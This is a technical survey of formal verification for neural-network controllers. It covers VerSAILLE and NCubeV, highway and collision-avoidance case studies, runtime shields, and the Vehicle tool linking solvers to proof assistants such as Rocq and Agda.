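VerSAILLE, from Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checks the network before anyone uses it. In the toy case, a network that reads p and outputs v⁺ must satisfy

p > 0 → p + T·v⁺ > 0

for every p. The left side is the invariant from the envelope's proof, and the right side is the ModelPlex condition. If the implication always holds, the network never leaves the envelope, so every step keeps p positive and the car is safe for ever.

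For example, let T = 0.5 and let the network compute v⁺ = −3·max(0, p − 1). The car stands still when p ≤ 1. When p > 1, its position after T seconds is p + T·v⁺ = 1.5 − 0.5p, which is positive only for p < 3. If the car starts at p = 4, it reverses at 9 m/s and reaches −0.5 half a second later. Tests that use only positions below 3 would not reveal the problem.

*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, points out that tools which check a network in isolation can't establish that the whole control system stays safe over time. VerSAILLE gets the missing argument about physics from the dL proof, and a theorem proved on paper connects that proof to the network check.

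The toy condition is linear, so most neural network verifiers can handle it. The highway condition contains squared speeds, which they can't. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote NCubeV, which handles polynomial conditions for networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of its inputs, so the network is linear on each of many regions, like the example on either side of p = 1. NCubeV works as follows:

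1. It encloses the curved parts of the condition between straight-line bounds.
2. It splits the inputs into pieces on which the resulting linear condition has a simple form.
3. An existing verifier, nnenum, searches each piece for regions where the network might break the condition.
4. On each region found, the network is a single linear formula. NCubeV inserts this formula into the original polynomial condition, and the solver Z3 decides whether the violation is real.

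Step 4 removes the false alarms that the straight-line bounds cause. NCubeV can also list every region in which the network leaves the envelope.

### Aircraft and airships in 2024

Teuber and colleagues first used NCubeV mainly on neural networks for airborne collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. They took the control envelope from an earlier dL proof. Each network has 270 neurons, and its advice depends on the previous advisory. For an intruder in level flight, two of the eight cases passed, in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one counterexample, the network advises a climbing pilot to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which brings the aircraft dangerously close six seconds later.

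Even the two successes depend on the intruder flying level. A partial search found counterexamples for both once the intruder could climb or descend.

NCubeV finished within five minutes for a cruise control that follows a car moving at constant speed. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It did very well in tests but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

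The largest networks verified had 270 neurons and roughly 11,000 parameters each, whereas the driving model that NVIDIA compresses for use in a vehicle has about 2 billion parameters. In the worst case, nnenum's running time doubles with each extra neuron, so faster computers won't close this gap.

VerSAILLE also needs a provably safe envelope. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a drone whose equations of motion are too complex for KeYmaera X and similar tools. The paper splits the problem into two checks, one that ignores the overall motion and one that covers only a limited time.

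### Two highway networks fail

Prebet and colleagues couldn't apply their theorem to the networks supplied with the highway case study. In the specification, a network can brake, keep the same speed or accelerate. The supplied networks instead change a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and other software adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "braking" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car still speeds up.

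They therefore trained a new network with the three specified actions and checked it for two cars. NCubeV found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network chooses an action that the envelope forbids. Such an action doesn't always cause a crash, because the envelope allows for the worst the other car might do. To look for crashes, Prebet and colleagues ran simulations from sample points in these regions. In the default setting, where the front car drives normally, they found 538 crashes, all of which could have been avoided by braking. When the front car made an emergency stop, they found 3,593 crashes.

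They then trained a second network under harsher conditions. At every control step, each other car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of the starting states were ones from which the car could still avoid a crash. The network was also smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, and they assumed that the brakes always deliver 5 m/s². It drove 1,000 test runs behind braking cars without a crash. The check, which now covered two to five cars, failed again:

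| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the check | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found, default setting | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found, braking setting | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The crash counts show that 1,000 successful test runs can miss thousands of starting states that lead to a crash. They are not crash rates, because every simulation started from a state in which NCubeV had already found a bad decision. They also don't show that the second network drives worse, because the check of that network covered more situations.

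### Zero crashes with a shield

Prebet and colleagues also tested the first network with a monitor and with a shield. They used 1,000 starting states from which the car could still avoid a crash. The front car made an emergency stop, and the network's car had only the minimum braking power:

| Controller | Average reward | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| With VeriPhy's monitor | 16.47 | 0% |
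| With the shield | 16.47 | 0% |

The shield also prevented all crashes in the default setting. It kept the car's speed unchanged in 6.3% of time steps, which never happened with the monitor. The monitor was a Python version without VeriPhy's proofs about machine code.

By itself, a result of no crashes in 1,000 runs would be compatible with a crash rate of about 0.3%. The dL proof would rule out even that rate, but only if the simulator behaved like the model, and it didn't.

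### The model and the simulator

Justified Speculative Control normally checks that the surroundings change as the dL model allows, and stops intervening when they don't. In highway-env, this would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They also had to relax the invariant's speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below 0 or above V.

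Other differences affected what the networks learned. The simulated brakes always work at full strength, although the specification allows weaker ones. The other cars follow a formula devised to study traffic jams and rarely brake hard, so a network trained among them gains little by leaving room for an emergency stop.

In 181 default simulations and 40 braking simulations of the second network, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the theorem rules out. The cause was numerical error in the simulator, which advances time in small steps. In the simplest scheme of this kind, a car keeps its old speed for the whole of each step. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s should stop in 90 m, but under this scheme it takes 91.5 m with 10 steps a second and 90.15 m with 100. The emergency-stop crashes disappeared when Prebet and colleagues used smaller steps, but almost all the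 crashes caused by the network itself remained.

Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong. They acknowledge that in another project the model might be wrong instead, and there might be no document to show which is right. Even if a model and a simulator agreed perfectly, somebody would still have to compare them with a real road. A proof in Lean or Isabelle would have the same limitation, since its theorem would also be about a model.

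Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" if a real system doesn't fit its model. A monitor can detect a mismatch and start the fallback, but this is certain to work only if the system's deviation from the model has a known limit. Suppose a proof assumes a car can brake at 5 m/s², but an icy road allows only 2 m/s². From 30 m/s, the car needs 225 m to stop instead of 90 m. A monitor that compares predicted and measured motion can't detect this until the car brakes, which may be too late.

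*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* measures how often the part of Autoware that follows a planned route fits its model. The test divides recorded simulator runs into stretches, each ending at a target point on the route. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, 83.9% of the stretches met all the model's conditions in a simple simulator, and 77.3% did in a more detailed one. The vehicle reached the target in every stretch that met the conditions. The proof gives no guarantee for the other stretches. Some of the mismatch comes from Autoware itself. Its controller was set to limit acceleration to 1 m/s², but the recordings contain values of up to 2.5 m/s².

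### Shields that adapt

A cautious model fits more real situations but makes the shield forbid more actions. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) noted that existing methods, including Justified Speculative Control, gave no formal guarantee when the environment broke the model's assumptions. It proposed a first method for cases where no single model is known in advance. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves some quantities in the model unknown, and the shield estimates them as it runs.

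In one of their examples, a train must stop before a given point. If the controller commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield knows only a lower and an upper bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. The two upper bounds limit how much the train can speed up before the controller's next turn. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train is certain to brake at no less than

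(lower bound on θ)·B − (upper bound on φ).

Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the train travels at 20 m/s. With a lower bound of 0.5 on θ and an upper bound of 0.1 on φ, the shield can rely on only 0.4 m/s² of braking and must reserve 500 m for stopping. If measurements improve these bounds to 0.9 and 0.02, it must reserve only 227 m. The user proves the envelope safe once, for all values of the bounds, so the train doesn't need a theorem prover on board. This proof includes showing that better bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

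Measurements contain noise, so a bound computed from them can be wrong. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a single measurement needs a margin of about 4.75σ to limit the chance of error to one in a million. Averaging 25 measurements reduces the margin to 0.95σ. The system starts with a total permitted probability of failure, and each update to a bound uses part of it. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most this total.

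A learned program can choose when to update the bounds and which measurements to combine, but it must do so without access to the measured values. Otherwise it could keep only the measurements that indicate strong braking. The shield also never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle.

Feng and colleagues compared agents with no shield, a fixed shield and an adaptive shield. The table shows the average total reward after training. The last column gives the average number of crashes during training without a shield:

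| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Unshielded crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost with the fixed one. The robot could reach its goal with the adaptive shield or with no shield, but not with the fixed shield, which never lets it use what it learns about the bridge's position.

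The guarantee still holds only if the real system matches the model for some values of the unknowns and the noise has the stated distribution. In the first train example, θ is constant. If the brakes weaken as they heat up, θ falls during the journey, and a shield using a lower bound on θ from the first few stops can allow a speed from which the train can no longer stop in time.

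## Neural controllers verified in general-purpose provers

The safety argument for the highway driver is split between KeYmaera X and NCubeV, and only a theorem proved on paper connects the two parts. Vehicle, a small language for stating what a neural network must do, makes this kind of connection inside a proof assistant. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, link Vehicle to the proof assistants Agda, Rocq and Isabelle, and to the commercial prover Imandra. They verify a car steered by a neural network in a crosswind and a device that gives patients an antibiotic.

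### One specification, two proofs

Let N be the network, and let Φ(f) be the claim that the whole system is safe when the function f is its controller. The user looks for a property ψ of the controller alone, such that

ψ(N), and ψ(f) → Φ(f) for every function f.

A solver checks ψ(N), and a person proves in a proof assistant that Φ(f) holds for every f with property ψ. Together these give Φ(N). Because the proof covers every such f, it does not depend on the network's internals, and if someone retrains the network, only ψ(N) needs checking again.

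Other tools follow the network and the physics together, one step at a time. Daggitt and colleagues say that such tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps, whereas a proof by induction in a proof assistant covers runs of any length.

The user writes ψ once, in Vehicle, and the compiler translates it into a training penalty, queries for the solver Marabou, and definitions for the proof assistant. The penalty measures how badly the network violates ψ. For example, if ψ requires an output of at most 5 and the network returns 7, the penalty can be 2. Training reduces the penalty on sampled inputs but doesn't guarantee ψ for all inputs, so the solver still has to check the trained network.

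### A car in a crosswind

A car drives along a straight road that extends 3 metres to each side of the centre line. The wind pushes the car sideways, and a neural network corrects its sideways velocity. Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Strother Moore published the original problem, without the neural network, in 1990.

Let p be the car's distance from the centre line, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed and s the latest sensor reading of p. Time moves in steps, and in this example a prime marks the value after one step, not a derivative:

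w' = w + d,  p' = p + v + w',  s' = p' + e',  v' = v + c(s', s).

The wind shift d is at most 1 in either direction, and the sensor error e' is at most 0.25. The network computes c from the new reading and the previous one. All values start at zero. The claim is that the car never leaves the road.

With perfect sensors, c = s − 2s' would be an excellent controller. If the wind rises from 0 to 1, the car moves to p = 1 and the controller sets v to −2. One step later the car is back at the centre, and the controller sets v to −1, which exactly cancels the wind. The property ψ requires the network to stay close to this formula:

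|c(s', s) + 2s' − s| < 1.25 whenever |s'| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, first proved in Agda that ψ keeps the car on the road. An invariant that works is that |p + v + w| < 2, |p| < 3 and s is within 0.25 of p. The sum p + v + w is the car's position after the next step if the wind doesn't change.

1. The next position is p' = p + v + w + d. The sum is below 2 in absolute value and d is at most 1, so |p'| < 3.
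2. Both readings are within 0.25 of positions on the road, so both are below 3.25 in absolute value and ψ applies.
3. Since v + w' = p' − p, the new sum is p' + v' + w' = 2p' − p + c(s', s).
4. Now replace p' by s' − e' and p by s − e, where e is the previous sensor error. The new sum becomes (c(s', s) + 2s' − s) − 2e' + e.
5. The bracket is below 1.25 in absolute value, 2e' is at most 0.5 and e is at most 0.25. The new sum is therefore below 2.

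The wind speed and the velocity can each grow without limit, because the proof only needs to control their sum with the position.

Daggitt and colleagues admit that this is a toy problem. They call their network of over 20,000 nodes complete overkill, since a formula with two terms would work. The property also allows the sideways velocity to change by almost 11 units in a single step, which is impossible for a real car.

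The theorem is also weaker than the original. An Imandra notebook reproduces the 1990 proof for a controller whose only input is which side of the centre line the car is on. That proof lists 13 good combinations of p and v + w, and shows that every step from a good state leads to another good state. It also shows that if the wind is constant for at least four steps, the car returns to the centre line and stays there. The property ψ doesn't guarantee this. The controller c = s − 2s' + 1 satisfies ψ, but with perfect sensors and a steady wind, the car drives one metre off centre for ever.

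### What Marabou receives

Networks learn better when their inputs are scaled, so this one receives x = (s + 4)/8 instead of a reading s in metres. The user writes ψ in metres, and Vehicle works out what it means for the scaled inputs. Let x₀ and x₁ be the scaled new and old readings, and y the network's output. Then 2s' − s = 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4, so ψ fails exactly when

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75  or  16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25

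for some x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Vehicle sends Marabou one query for each inequality. Marabou searches for inputs that make the network satisfy it, and if both searches fail, ψ holds. If a search succeeds, Vehicle converts the counterexample back to metres.

Marabou accepts only linear inequalities. The compiler rejects a property that multiplies two sensor readings, for instance, and explains which part caused the problem.

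Exporting ψ to a proof assistant raises a different difficulty, because Vehicle treats every condition as true or false, while Agda and Rocq distinguish conditions that a program can compute from statements that need a proof. "This reading is at most 3.25" can be either, but "the network satisfies ψ for all readings" can only be a statement, because the proof assistant has no copy of the network to evaluate. Vehicle's type checker determines which kind each expression must be and produces two versions of any definition that serves both purposes.

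### An antibiotic dose in Rocq

The second system is continuous. A device measures the concentration of the antibiotic vancomycin in a patient's blood, and a network chooses the next dose from this reading and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit.

Let A be the amount of drug that the blood has not yet absorbed and C the concentration in the blood. Primes are derivatives again. The standard model, which treats the body as a single container of volume V, is

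A' = −k_a·A,  C' = (k_a/V)·A − k_e·C,

where k_a is the absorption rate and k_e the elimination rate. After a dose D at time 0, with no drug in the blood, the solution is

C(D, t) = D·k_a/(V(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)).

The concentration peaks at t* = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e) and then falls. In the paper's example, k_a = 4.5, k_e = 3.5, V = 10 and the limit is 30. The peak comes after 0.25 time units, when a dose of 100 has raised the concentration by 4.15. The equations are linear, so the concentrations from separate doses add up.

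Here ψ requires that, for every starting concentration c from 0 to the limit,

c + C(N(x), t*) ≤ limit,

where x is the full list of measurements, including c. The dose N(x) must also not be negative. At c = 20, for example, the network may give at most about 241 units.

The proof that ψ is enough assumes that the interval between doses is at least t*, so that every earlier dose is past its peak when the next one arrives. It is an induction on the number of doses:

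- Until the new dose, the claim is the induction hypothesis.
- After the new dose, the contributions of all earlier doses only fall, so together they never exceed their total at the moment of dosing. The new dose contributes at most its peak. By ψ, these two amounts add up to no more than the limit.

This covers any number of doses and every moment between them, including systems where the drug builds up over many doses. The drug hardly builds up in the example, where doses are 2 units of time apart and less than 1% of a dose's peak is left when the next one arrives.

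Marabou can't handle exponentials, but once the patient's constants are fixed, the peak is a constant multiple of the dose. The user supplies lower and upper estimates of the two exponentials at t*, such as 0.4149 and 0.415 for e^(−k_e·t*). CoqInterval, a Rocq library for numerical bounds, proves that each exact value lies between its two estimates.

Daggitt and colleagues used Vehicle to train a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons (about 9,000 parameters) on the specification, and Marabou to verify it. They meant to show that some network satisfies ψ, not that this one treats patients well, since a device that always gives a dose of zero also satisfies ψ.

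The Rocq proof works for any positive k_a and k_e that differ, but each run of Marabou covers only one choice of constants, so a patient who eliminates the drug more slowly needs a new run. The check also covers only ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100, so the theorem doesn't apply to a child.

### What the dosing theorem leaves out

The Rocq proof starts from the formula for C(D, t) rather than from the differential equations, so it needs no theorem about the existence of solutions. Readers can check the formula by differentiating it. Daggitt and colleagues say the main thing the Rocq libraries lack for harder systems is a general Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which Affeldt and colleagues have since proved.

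A more practical gap in the printed definitions is that the theorem's total concentration counts only the device's own doses. Drug that was already in the blood affects the first dose but is missing from the total, and so from the network's later inputs. Suppose elimination is slow, with k_e = 0.1, doses are 1 unit of time apart, and the patient starts at the limit of 30, so the first dose is zero. At the next dose the patient's concentration is still 27, but in the model it is 0, and ψ allows a dose that adds 30. The real concentration would reach about 55. A device that measures the blood correctly would read 27 and give a smaller dose, so the fault is in the model. Including that initial drug in the total would fix it, and the same induction would work.

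The exported property also differs slightly from ψ because Daggitt and colleagues had to adapt the specification to how Marabou treats strict inequalities. In the version printed in their appendix, the dose must always be positive, and it must be below 0.001 within 1% of the limit. ψ requires a dose of zero at a concentration of exactly 30, so this network violates it. The excess is at most 0.00004, which is medically irrelevant, but the theorem as stated doesn't apply to such a network.

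### Four provers

Each new prover needs a translator in the Vehicle compiler, which is written in Haskell, and a small companion library in the prover itself. The largest item is usually a theory of tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks take as input and return as output. Daggitt and colleagues report the following numbers of lines of code:

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
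| Tensor library | 192 | 939 | 783 (already existed) | 1,055 |
| Other code in the prover | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Translator in Vehicle | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Checks the stored solver result | yes | yes | no | no |

Connecting Vehicle to training software and solvers took about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python, so sharing that code between provers saves a lot of work.

Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind car safe in all four provers, but the dosing device only in Rocq. The device's proof takes about 1,200 lines and uses around 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries. Agda's standard library has no standard version of the real numbers, so the car proof there uses fractions. Imandra has real numbers but no exponential function or derivatives. Isabelle already has most of the necessary analysis. This supports the case for general libraries, because connecting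 each prover takes nearly the same effort, but what one can then prove depends on the mathematics already there.

The work also added the tensor theory to Mathematical Components and a lemma about the derivative of the maximum of two functions to MathComp-Analysis.

### Why the network stays outside

Many proof assistants can call outside solvers, and the specification language for those solvers is usually part of the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the specification language separate from the proof assistant when working with neural networks.

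The most obvious difficulty is size. A trained network may have millions of parameters, and the PyTorch format has about 3,500 kinds of operation. Earlier attempts to put trained networks into Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra supported three kinds and had trouble scaling. For networks with large inputs, such as images, even translating ψ into solver queries may be too slow inside a proof assistant.

Their other reasons concern how people build networks. Training needs libraries such as PyTorch, and a finished network often has to run on custom chips, which no proof assistant they know of supports. Anything built inside one prover would be useless to users of the others. Machine learning engineers are also unlikely to learn a proof assistant just to train a network.

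They think nothing is lost, because they know of no practical safety proof that has to reason about the inside of a network. The two examples support this, since each ψ describes only inputs and outputs. Such a ψ would be harder to find for a network that steers from camera images, because nobody can write down exactly which images show a work zone.

### Who checks the join

Daggitt and colleagues, including VerSAILLE's lead author Samuel Teuber, criticise VerSAILLE for joining the network's proof and the system's proof by hand. They say it lacks "mechanised guarantees about alignment" between the two.

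The criticism is fair, because in VerSAILLE a person has to make sure that the formula from KeYmaera X and the formula given to NCubeV mean the same thing. In Vehicle, both translations come from the same file, and the proof assistant checks that ψ is the property the safety proof needs.

The drawback is that users have to trust more software than the prover's kernel. They must trust Marabou's answer, because the kernel doesn't check a proof of ψ(N), and they must trust the Vehicle compiler to translate ψ correctly in both directions. A 2025 paper by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, also called *Vehicle*, reports Agda proofs that the translations for training and for Marabou are correct, but no such proof for the export to proof assistants. The 2026 paper gives a pen-and-paper argument that one stage of the export preserves meaning, assuming that the type checker and other parts of the compiler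 are correct.

Daggitt and colleagues consider a mismatch unlikely because Vehicle's language is much simpler than a proof assistant's, but their printed Rocq file for the crosswind car contains one. The scaled input should be (s + 4)/8, as it is in the Agda and Imandra files. The Rocq file has s + 4/8, which Rocq parses as s + 0.5. When s is 2, the real network receives 0.75, but the Rocq statement describes its output at 2.5, which Marabou did not check. Because the network is a black box in Rocq, the safety proof can still succeed, but it then applies to a car whose network receives wrongly scaled inputs.

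Users also have to trust a stored result. Running Marabou can take hours, while people recheck their proofs several times a minute, so Vehicle saves the answer with a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if the file does. When Agda or Rocq checks the proof, Vehicle compares the hashes, and the proof fails if the network has been retrained. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* lists some exceptions. Agda may not detect a change until the user starts a new session. Isabelle users must track changes themselves. A Rocq user who exports without the stored result gets ψ as an axiom, whether or not any solver has checked it.

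In Rocq, ψ is an axiom, so if a typing error makes it impossible to satisfy, users can prove anything from it, including 0 = 1. The Isabelle export is safer because it makes ψ an assumption of a named group of theorems, so a contradiction affects only that group.

Marabou's answers, even when correct, apply to a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use rounded numbers, sometimes with only 4 bits each. For the car, a small safety margin in ψ could cover the rounding errors, but somebody would have to prove how large they can get.

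Solvers that produce proofs would remove Marabou from the trusted base. Imandra already has a verified checker that can import proofs from Marabou, and Daggitt and colleagues plan to connect this checker to Vehicle. *Vancomycert*, another case study of the dosing device, also treats the chain of evidence between solver and proof assistant as a central problem.

VerSAILLE is still ahead in one respect, because Vehicle can't yet verify the highway driver, however good the proof assistant's library is. The highway envelope has polynomial conditions, which NCubeV can handle but Marabou can't. Vehicle can express such conditions, but NCubeV doesn't yet read the standard file format that Vehicle needs.

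### A connection to Lean

Vehicle's manual doesn't mention an export to Lean. In the June 2026 talk *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt named Lean among the proof assistants that could do the system-level part, and estimated that adding a new prover takes about 800 lines of Haskell and 200 lines of prover code.

*TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks inside the proof assistant Lean, an approach that Daggitt and colleagues call impractical. Engineers normally convert a PyTorch network to a standard file and then to a solver's format, and each conversion can change the network's meaning. TorchLean uses one Lean definition for both running and verifying the network. According to its package page, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the code that calculates gradients for training is also written in Lean. On a graphics processor, however, the calculations run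 in outside code that the Lean proofs don't cover. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to write certificates, which automated solvers and Lean then check.

Mathlib would need very little added to handle the crosswind car, because the proof consists of an induction and some linear inequalities that Lean's tactics handle automatically. A Lean user could prove "for every f, ψ(f) → Φ(f)" today without Vehicle or any added axioms, and only ψ(N) would have to come from outside Lean.

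Mathlib has the exponentials, logarithms and derivatives needed for the dosing device. A user would also need to prove the numerical bounds that the Rocq proof establishes with CoqInterval. There are only four, so the user could derive them by hand from Mathlib's general estimates for the exponential function.

Systems whose equations have no solution formula, such as a drone or a walking robot, are harder to verify. Mathlib's local existence theorem may guarantee a solution for only part of the time between two consecutive outputs of the network, so these proofs would need the missing theorem about solutions that stay in a compact set.
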